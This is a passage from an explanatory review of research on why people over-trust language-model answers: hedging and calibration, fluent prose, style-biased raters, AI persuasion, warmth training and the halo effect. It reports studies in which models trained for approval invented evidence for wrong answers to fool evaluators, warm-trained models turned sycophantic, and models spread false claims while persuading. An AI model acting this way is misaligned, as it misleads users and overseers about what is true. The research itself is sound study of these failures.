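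Readers also interpret these phrases differently. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most doubtful phrases than speakers of most of the other languages, and Japanese speakers read less into the most confident ones. A literal translation of a well-calibrated English hedge could therefore mislead readers of another language. Even within one language, people treat a hedge as a range rather than a precise number, and the English speakers' limits were 23 percentage points apart on average.

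### An internal signal, but an imperfect one

Language models appear to have some internal measure of factuality, although some researchers claimed in 2023 that they lack any. Without one, a model's hedging could not reflect how likely its answer is to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well above chance in three older models, with an AUC of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and 0.78 for GPT-4o mini on trivia. The signal that Nguyen and colleagues found for unanswerable questions also counts against the 2023 claim.

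Repeated answers and token probabilities show how likely a model is to give an answer, which is only indirect evidence that the answer is true. A model that learned a popular error may repeat it 20 times out of 20. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) also point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that tools trained to detect truth from a model's internal activity often work poorly on new kinds of question.

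In the reviewed studies, AUC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. In a simulation, a model answered 75 of 100 questions correctly. With an AUC of 0.71, cutting its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also withhold 52% of the correct ones, or 39 of the 75. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of them.

This is an argument for hedging. A model could give answers in which it has 60% confidence with a suitable warning, instead of withholding them all, and let the reader decide. Yona, Geva and Matias go further and would call only confident errors hallucinations. Under that definition, a model could lower its hallucination rate by adding "probably" to false statements, a drawback discussed in the first section. Their practical proposal, that a model's wording should match its internal confidence, does not require this definition.

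Calibration also depends on which internal signal is used to measure confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) found that, in a puzzle task, token probabilities gave an average confidence of 97% when only 53% of the moves were right. Asking the model how likely each puzzle piece was to be the intended one reduced the expected calibration error from 0.44 to 0.15. A developer therefore cannot assume that the signal that works best on an exam will also work best in a conversation.

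### How training favours confident wording

Some confident wording comes from pretraining. Encyclopedias, textbooks and news reports mostly state facts without hedges. Yona, Geva and Matias note that models trained on authoritative internet text rarely express doubt on their own.

Post-training can then reward confidence directly. To a human rater who cannot check the date, "The lighthouse opened in 1874" may look more competent than "It probably opened in 1874, but I'm not sure". Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer raters would prefer, and then train the assistant to score well with it. A small preference for assertive wording can therefore affect answers on every subject, including those where the assistant is usually wrong. This is separate from the reward for guessing described earlier, because a guess can still be worded as a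 guess.

According to Poelitz and colleagues, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Zhou and colleagues, argues that training on human preferences can penalise expressions of uncertainty. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites Leng and colleagues and Damani and colleagues as evidence that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning. Terranova and colleagues found that post-training made confidence estimates based on token probabilities and repeated answers worse calibrated, though generally better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But it improved the calibration of hedges and stated percentages, probably because those require a model to follow instructions.

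Training can also reward honest uncertainty. One method asks the model for a confidence value and scores it with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability. The Brier score from the first section is an example. If a model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question, stating 70% gives an average penalty of

$$0.7 \times (0.7-1)^2 + 0.3 \times (0.7-0)^2 = 0.21$$

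Stating 99% confidence raises the penalty to about 0.29, and stating 50% raises it to 0.25. The model therefore gets the lowest penalty when its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes. If a model states 95% almost every time, it rarely states 60% and so has little chance to learn when 60% would score better. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this problem and proposes using example answers to change the model's usual confidence values before reinforcement learning begins.

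It is hard to write training examples that teach a model to hedge, because the right hedge depends on which facts that particular model has learned. Training it to write "I'm not sure" about a fact it has learned teaches it to express false doubt, and what it has learned can change as training continues. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, instead of using its internal confidence.

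According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a fine-tuning method that Eikema and colleagues published in 2025 improved the match between hedges and confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias cite two other 2025 studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that the commercial models GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still did not hedge reliably. Prompting is not an easy substitute for better training. When Liu and Cohan told four models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty, the confidence behind different hedges varied less in all four.

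### Overstating a source

An answer can also get every name and number right and still be too confident about what a document shows. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested this in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, using a task that a reporter might do. They collected 300 news articles, court documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. In July and August 2025, they gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM sets of 10, 100 or 300 of these documents and asked five questions about them. ChatGPT received only the two smaller sets because of its upload limit.

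Of the 40 responses, 12 (30%) contained at least one hallucination, which here includes claims about the documents that their text did not support. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. The 30% is a rough figure because there were so few responses and only one person marked them, and the kinds of error are more informative than the rate.

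Few of the errors were invented facts. More often, a tool added an interpretation, such as saying that an article was "written for a general audience" when nothing in it indicated this. The tools also presented opinions as facts, so a senator's view that TikTok was dangerous could become a plain statement that it was. A reader who saw only that statement would not know whose judgement it was or that anyone might disagree.

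Summaries of research can also be overconfident. Suppose a trial finds that a drug reduced migraines in 40 adults over two weeks, and a model writes, "The drug reduces migraines." The change from "reduced" to "reduces" is easy to miss, but it extends the result from those 40 people to everyone, including children and people who take the drug for years. The broader claim may be true, but the trial does not establish it, and the summary leaves out how small the trial was.

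A hedge would not necessarily fix this. Hagar and colleagues found that phrases such as "is seen as" still left out who held the view. Readers can judge how far to trust a result much better from "A trial of 40 adults found that the drug reduced migraines over two weeks", which has no hedge, than from "The drug may reduce migraines".

### What readers take from an answer

Steyvers and colleagues measured how confident people were in models' answers, using 301 participants in the United States. Participants read a question and a model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right, without seeing the model's token probabilities. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants' estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. On multiple-choice questions,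 participants generally overestimated the answers' accuracy.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much people overestimate models in daily use. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so only 50–63% of the answers were right. People used to better performance would guess too high. The choice of questions does not explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the models' explanations could have contained clues.

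In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length. Participants' confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, even though longer explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) and 0.57 for answers of about nine words that gave no reasons.

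The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. Participants' calibration and AUC improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to correct an answer they doubted. When they rejected the model's choice, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

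### Hedges that prompt people to check

A warning is more useful to people who can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 participants eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight questions. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge.

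| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |

First-person hedges raised participants' accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. An exploratory analysis linked the improvement to participants accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

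Surprisingly, the hedges helped even though the researchers placed them at random on right and wrong answers. Participants who saw first-person hedges did their own search 34% of the time when an answer was hedged, compared with 23% when it was not. But their accuracy was nearly the same on hedged and unhedged answers, at 76% and 74%. The hedges may have made them more careful in general without helping them identify which answers to doubt.

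Random hedges help only if the AI is often wrong. If 19 of every 20 answers were right, they would mostly waste the reader's time and might make people reject good answers. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid them. In this experiment, participants with no AI did as well as those who saw the hedges.

The choice of phrase makes a large difference to how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured this for dozens of openings:

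| Opening | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The results are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The smaller differences may therefore be noise, but the jump from 4% to 52% is not. If a model uses "I'm not sure" for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, most people will probably ignore the answer, which is also a mistake.

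### The objection to hedging everything

If every answer begins with "I may be wrong", the phrase cannot help readers decide which answers to check. Yona, Geva and Matias make this point about their own proposal. Uniform hedging can still be well calibrated if the hedge matches the model's overall accuracy. A permanent notice below the chat window that the AI can make mistakes has the same limitation.

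The experiment by Poelitz and colleagues shows how much the placement of a hedge matters. In the puzzle task, a person described a piece and an AI chose one to place. Then 210 participants reviewed recorded moves and judged whether the AI had chosen correctly. When they saw only the AI's usual message and not the board, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones (AUC 0.50).

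The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to each message, and a hedge when they knew the move was wrong. Participants now accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. This is a best case, because no real system can identify exactly which of its answers are wrong. When the hedges were instead based on the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance, participants deferred to the hedges but didn't make better decisions.

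This seems to conflict with the medical experiment, where random hedges helped. The difference may be that the medical participants could search the web, so a badly placed hedge made them spend a little time checking, and sometimes they found a mistake. Participants in the puzzle study had to judge from the message alone. If that explanation is right, hedges need to be most accurate when readers can't check the answer.

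The precise descriptions helped even without a hedge, because participants could compare them with the original instruction. A chatbot could let users make the same comparison by stating how it interpreted their question. Yona, Geva and Matias recommend stating the reason for the doubt, since "It depends on what you meant" and "I don't recall the date" call for different responses from the user. They also suggest hedging only the doubtful detail, such as one date or one line of code, so that the hedge does not cast doubt on the whole answer.

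Another option is to make a doubtful claim less specific. In *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), 148 people read AI-written biographies in one of five versions. One version highlighted doubtful details, another removed them and a third made them vaguer, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". Removing details or making them vaguer led to more trust than highlighting them, and readers did not think the answers were any worse.

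The extra trust was reasonable here because human annotators had identified the false details and the researchers had checked the rewritten text. A chatbot would have to find the doubtful details itself. When Yona, Aharoni and Geva asked their 2024 models to be less specific whenever they were uncertain, faithfulness scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.54, about the same as for a model that always sounds certain.

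## Fluent writing that is taken for accuracy

Even without confident wording such as "certainly", an answer can convince people more than it should because it reads well. Language models nearly always write grammatical, well-organised prose, and people tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease "processing fluency".

### Ease of reading and judgements of truth

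In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether people are more likely to believe statements that are easier to read. They showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", and asked whether each was true. Some were in colours that stand out against the white background, such as blue and red, and others were in fainter ones, such as yellow and light blue. Students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict and the clearer ones significantly more often, even though the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

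The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation. In a meta-analysis of 70 studies, Dechêne and colleagues (2010) found that repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process, has an effect of about half a standard deviation. Readable handwriting, clear fonts, clean audio and a familiar accent also make information easier to process, according to *Metacognitive experiences as information*, a review by Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021).

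Knowing the subject does not fully protect people from taking fluency for accuracy. Augenstein and colleagues quote a review that found effects of fluency "among intelligent people, despite contradictory knowledge". But people can be taught to respond differently. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) trained participants to associate ease with falsehood, though this was harder to teach when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. Chatbot users probably get little practice of this kind, since they seldom find out which fluent answers were wrong.

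The colour experiment shows that ease of reading alone can affect belief. But the effect was small, and a coloured four-word sentence is very different from a page of chatbot prose, so the experiment gives no reliable estimate of how much good writing adds to a chatbot's credibility.

### Why polish used to be a better clue

Judging a text's accuracy by its polish made some sense when people did all the writing. Someone who writes a clear, well-organised leaflet about kidney stones has usually had to learn the vocabulary, read other accounts and revise a few drafts. Plenty of polished human writing is wrong, but polish and knowledge often went together because writing well took this work.

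How much a clue should change a reader's mind depends on how much more often it accompanies right answers than wrong ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{polished})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{polished})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{polished} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{polished} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose 80% of accurate leaflets are polished and only 20% of inaccurate ones are. Polish then multiplies the odds that a leaflet is accurate by four. If a chatbot's answers are polished 99% of the time whether they are right or wrong, polish doesn't change the odds. If the chatbot is right 75% of the time, a polished answer has a 75% chance of being right. A reader who still multiplies the odds by four, out of habit, will be 92% confident in it.

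*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses "fluency" to mean the probability a model assigns to a piece of text, not how easily a person reads it. In most conditions, the models gave their own wrong answers at least as high a probability as correct answers taken from an outside source. They gave random wrong answers a much lower probability than the same correct ones, so the probabilities did contain some information about truth. But a model's own mistakes are in its natural wording, which hides that information.

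### Raters who reward style

When developers use people's preferences to train or compare models, people can favor an answer because it is well written or confidently worded, whether or not it is accurate.

In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that the smaller models had learned its style and little of its factual knowledge. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and then gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The models did not get better at the tasks, but the share of their wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming problems.

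Smooth writing explains only part of Wen's result. The trained models also selected or invented evidence for wrong answers, and their programs became less readable, whereas a pure fluency effect should have made them more readable. Training for approval reinforces whatever gets past the evaluator, not only good prose.

Some leaderboards try to subtract the effect of style. On Chatbot Arena, visitors vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. In 2024, its operators began estimating how much voters reward length and formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. In simplified form, the calculation is

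$$\log\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = (\beta_A - \beta_B) + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)$$

where $\beta$ is a model's strength, $s$ measures a feature of style such as length, and $\gamma$ is the value voters place on that feature. The corrected ranking uses only the strengths. AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model does the judging, introduced a similar correction for length in the same year.

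These corrections make it harder to climb a leaderboard by adding bullet points. They do not account for whether a voter believed something false, so votes for a short, plain, well-written falsehood still count in full. They may also overcorrect, because a longer answer sometimes wins by containing more useful information.

### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of the conflict between persuading people and informing them. In the study, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. In the main conditions, the researchers told the model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A model with web search then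 rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate, with one clear exception:

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
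| Choosing each reply with a program trained to predict persuasion (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 points, possibly chance | +4.9 points |

The most persuasive of eight prompts instructed the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It was 27% more persuasive than a prompt that only instructed the model to be persuasive. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time with the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts.

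The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A person in one of those conversations would therefore see six or seven false claims instead of about one, and roughly three times as many true claims as average. One plausible explanation for the higher error rate is that a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of ones it can state accurately.

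In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with people, including champion debaters. The models were more persuasive than every group of people. They averaged 294 words per reply and responded almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

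Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. With only 13 groups, that difference may not mean much. More worryingly, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the other side had "lied or made things up". False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

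The follow-up also gives some reason to doubt that style drives persuasion. The models used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for intensifiers and hedges did not reduce the models' advantage. Participants may have been responding mainly to what looked like a large body of evidence. Fluent writing still matters, because it lets a model present 37 claims in one conversation without the text reading like a list of assertions.

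### Whether the truth has an advantage

Accurate arguments might still win if true positions have better evidence behind them. Two 2026 papers give different answers.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as slightly stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), although 26.5% of the claims on that side were false, compared with 11.8% on the other. Very large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against the theory, which is one sign that the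 truth has an advantage.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models were modestly more persuasive when they argued for the truth. When a model and a participant disagreed, the model was persuasive 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 71% of the time if it was not. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points on participants' first trials (82% against 60%) to 3 on their last (81% against 78%). The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result is tentative.

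When Costello and colleagues told an ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracies fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to argue against them barely changed. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But even with the instruction, belief in the conspiracy rose by about 5 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations. A set of true statements can mislead through what it leaves out, like the claim about halving the risk of stroke in an earlier section.

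The models in these experiments were told to persuade people, and most of those in the conspiracy study were also allowed to lie. An assistant answering a question about train times has no such instructions or permission. The results show how poorly readers screen claims during a conversation, but they are much weaker evidence of how often ordinary answers mislead readers.

### Training a model to sound warm

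Training a model to write in a different style may also change how accurate its answers are. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* after a 2025 preprint. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be friendlier and more empathetic while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked the original and retrained models the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

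The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points, ranging from 4.9 on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The increase reached 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably reflects the harder conditions.

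Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, direct rewrites of the same conversations. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals to 13 points lower, so the training process alone did not seem to be the cause.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source, once with warm rewrites and once with the original replies. If warmth is to blame, the original replies should do less damage. On the three factual tests that the two studies share (misconceptions, trivia and medicine), the average changes in accuracy work out as follows:

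| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |

Averaged over the three models, both kinds of training lowered scores by about 6 points. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the drop to training on conversations unlike the test questions. When the training data resembled the tests, training on warm replies did little or no harm to these three models.

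Ibrahim and colleagues used cold rewrites as their control, while Shi and colleagues used the original replies. Cold rewrites may improve accuracy by making answers more direct. That would hide any damage from the training itself and make warmth look worse than it is. The original replies are better for isolating the effect of warmth, but Shi and colleagues tested them only on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and with about ten times as much data. Ibrahim and colleagues used their cold control on larger models, including GPT-4o. Training one large model separately on the warm, cold and original replies would do much to settle the disagreement.

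Prompting avoids the problem because it changes a model's tone without training. Both teams found that a warm prompt could lower accuracy, though less consistently than Ibrahim's training did. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, it cut GPT-4o-mini's score on trivia from 73% to 62%. They graded those answers by matching text, so some chattier replies may have been marked wrong because of their wording. The same prompt raised a small Llama model's score on mathematics problems from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the prompt's detailed instructions encouraged the model to reason. A prompt that asked for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones gave GPT-4o-mini its best trivia score. So warmth probably reduces accuracy for some models and tasks, but developers may be able to avoid much of the loss by limiting where the model uses a warm tone.

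AI companies may have little commercial reason to make their models put accuracy before agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and repeatedly challenged its answers to questions about common misconceptions. Its accuracy was 82% when they told it to put accuracy before agreement, 60% with no special instruction and 9% when they told it to agree with and validate the user. In separate studies, about 400 people discussed policy questions with these versions or got feedback on emails they had written. They rated the version told to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and as less trustworthy than the version with no special instruction.

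The more agreeable versions did not get higher ratings than the ordinary one, and the researchers found no significant differences in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails. Participants also had little chance to notice the accurate version's advantage, since a debate about a four-day week has no single correct answer. But a company that relied on such ratings would reject an instruction that raised accuracy under pressure by 22 points.

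### What good prose does for the reader

Clear writing also makes claims easier to check. A reader can check "The bridge opened in 1931" against a source in a minute, but in a tangled paragraph the date may be hard to find, or it may be unclear which bridge is meant. Headings help people find the part they need, and plain sentences make contradictions easier to spot. Deliberately worse prose would remove these benefits along with any unearned trust, so it would not be safer.

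Fluency and accuracy have also improved together. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, larger models were more persuasive and more accurate when all had received the same later training. The best net score on AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test described earlier, rose from under 5 to 67 in about a year, even though the test was made slightly harder. As models make fewer mistakes, readers who trust a fluent answer are misled less often. But the remaining mistakes are no easier to spot, and readers who rarely encounter one have less reason to check.

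Persuasion can also correct errors. After the conversations that promoted conspiracies, Costello and colleagues had a second AI rebut the false claims. In the first experiment, participants' belief fell 19 points, to below its original level.

### Separating style from content

Most of these experiments changed style and content at once. A model that writes longer replies also makes more claims, and a warm model may give a different answer. To isolate the effect of style on readers, researchers would have to write each claim in smooth and clumsy versions, include both true and false claims, and show each participant only one version. The pattern of acceptance would then show what the style did. These numbers are invented:

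| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 70% | 40% |
| Smooth, if style only adds credibility | 80% | 50% |
| Smooth, if style helps people judge | 80% | 30% |

In the second row, readers accept more claims, both true and false, and are no better at telling them apart. In the third row, clear writing has helped readers distinguish true claims from false ones. Testing only true claims would not reveal this difference, because smooth writing raises acceptance of true claims from 70% to 80% in both rows.

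It is hard to rewrite a text without changing its content. Adding "because" between two sentences, for example, adds a causal claim, so someone would need to compare the versions claim by claim. Ibrahim and colleagues checked a sample of 50 rewritten messages against the originals, which would catch a common problem but could easily miss a rare one. Letting half of the participants search the web would also help, since the main benefit of clear writing may be that it makes claims easier to look up.

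The same method would work for testing the people and programs that grade models. If an evaluator gives a fluent version of a wrong answer a higher mark than a clumsy version, the difference directly measures how much style affects that evaluator's marks. Leaderboard operators have to estimate this effect from answers that also differ in many other ways.

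## Trust carried over from one subject to another: the halo effect

People can also trust a chatbot's answer because it did a different task well earlier. Psychologists first described this habit in how people judge each other. In 1920, Edward Thorndike reported that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character agreed too closely to be separate judgements. An officer who thought well of a soldier in one respect tended to rate him higher in the others, which Thorndike called a halo.

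In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students one of two interviews with the same lecturer, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his accent and appearance appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. They did not realise that liking or disliking him had affected these ratings.

With chatbots, the halo effect occurs when people who trust a chatbot on one subject carry that trust over to another. Augenstein and colleagues give the example of a chatbot trained before 2019, which may have no information about COVID-19 and so may give wrong answers in a health crisis. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any appealing quality, such as fluency or politeness, that leads people to assume a chatbot is accurate.

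The halo effect differs from automation bias, a tendency to defer to machines in general. Someone with automation bias might accept the first answer a chatbot ever gives them. With a halo effect, trust depends on the chatbot's earlier performance, so poor answers about grammar should also lower trust in its answers about history. An experiment can therefore separate the two by randomly varying the chatbot's earlier performance.

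### When carrying trust over is reasonable

Carrying over some trust is sensible. People who are good at mathematics tend to be good at reading too, and newer chatbots tend to beat older ones on most subjects.

Suppose half of all chatbots are strong, with 90% accuracy on grammar and 80% on local history, and the other half are weak, with 60% and 50%. A user trying an unfamiliar chatbot should expect 65% accuracy on history. If it then gets ten grammar questions right in a row, there is a 98% chance that it is a strong one, and the user should expect about 79% accuracy on history.

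Raising the estimate from 65% to 79% is a sound inference, but raising it to 90% because that is how well the chatbot does on grammar is the halo effect. Evidence that people carry trust between subjects therefore shows a mistake only if they carry over more than the link between the subjects justifies.

### One assistant, three tasks

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested the halo effect most directly, in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 US adults work with one AI assistant on three kinds of task, in random order. The assistant was really a script, set to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on planning a day trip and 90% on questions about pictures. For each of the ten items in a task, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the AI's chance of being right next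 time.

Participants whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next 3 to 4 points higher, before seeing any of its results. At that rate, someone who ended the first task at 90% would start the second about 20 points above someone who ended it at 30%.

The AI's actual accuracy in one task predicted participants' starting estimates for the next, in an analysis that left out their own earlier estimates. Personality cannot explain this, because the task order was random. This is better evidence of transfer than the link between participants' earlier and later estimates, which might exist simply because trusting people give high numbers throughout. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with a starting estimate 8.4 points higher. The analysis of earlier and later estimates allowed for differences between participants, but may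 not have removed them completely, because each person changed tasks only twice.

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of trust between tasks as the rational response. That seems too strict, because participants knew they were still using the same AI and could reasonably treat its performance on one task as some evidence of how it would do on the next. The experiment shows that trust transfers, but it doesn't show that a transfer of 3 or 4 points in ten is too much.

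A wrong initial estimate may also be slow to correct. Within each task, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, even though they saw the correct answer every time. Chatbot users seldom get such clear feedback. The estimates also affected behaviour, since participants with higher estimates were more likely to let the AI answer.

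### Which subjects people connect

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) suggests that trust spreads mainly between subjects that people see as related. The study collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

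For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate. According to a program trained on their responses, a wrong answer about chemistry would probably affect expectations about metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom would not affect expectations about arithmetic. This counts against a broad halo in which one good answer raises trust in everything. But a general impression may take more than one answer to form, and these participants saw only one before revising, while those in the Biswas experiment saw ten from the same assistant.

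A correct answer can lead people to misplace their trust in a model on another question, even a closely related one. Llama 2, a model from 2023, correctly tracked the positions of players in a football match, then failed a problem with very similar wording. It also got an economics calculation right but a basic arithmetic question wrong. In both cases, participants who saw the right answer had become more confident that the model would answer the other question correctly.

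A more capable model can therefore give people worse results if they choose what to ask it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question. If users recognise the first model's limits and ask it only arithmetic, all its answers will be right. But if they see the second model solve a hard calculus problem and ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

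To look for this problem in real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers:

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $b$ is the person's estimate that it will be right, and $\alpha$ is the weight on wrong answers. A weight of 1 represents someone who uses the model whenever they think it is at least 50% likely to be right. A weight of 99 represents someone who wants to be 99% sure. The researchers then scaled the average score to between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

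| Model | Used at 50% confidence | Used at 90% | Used at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of eight models when mistakes counted for little and the worst when they counted very heavily. At the 99% setting, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would have given its wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, compared with about 61% for the much weaker Alpaca.

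The reversal is therefore based on a difference of about one percentage point in 500 sampled pairs of questions, and a program estimated people's beliefs. Because of the scaling, making fewer mistakes also barely improves a model's score. So the result shows only that users might be slightly less suspicious of GPT-4's wrong answers, not that they would get more of them. More strikingly, people would have been about equally unsuspicious of every model's mistakes.

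### Judging a model as if it were a person

People may judge which of an AI's abilities go together by thinking of other people. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them, and people solved 67%. The problems people found hard were no harder than the others for ChatGPT.

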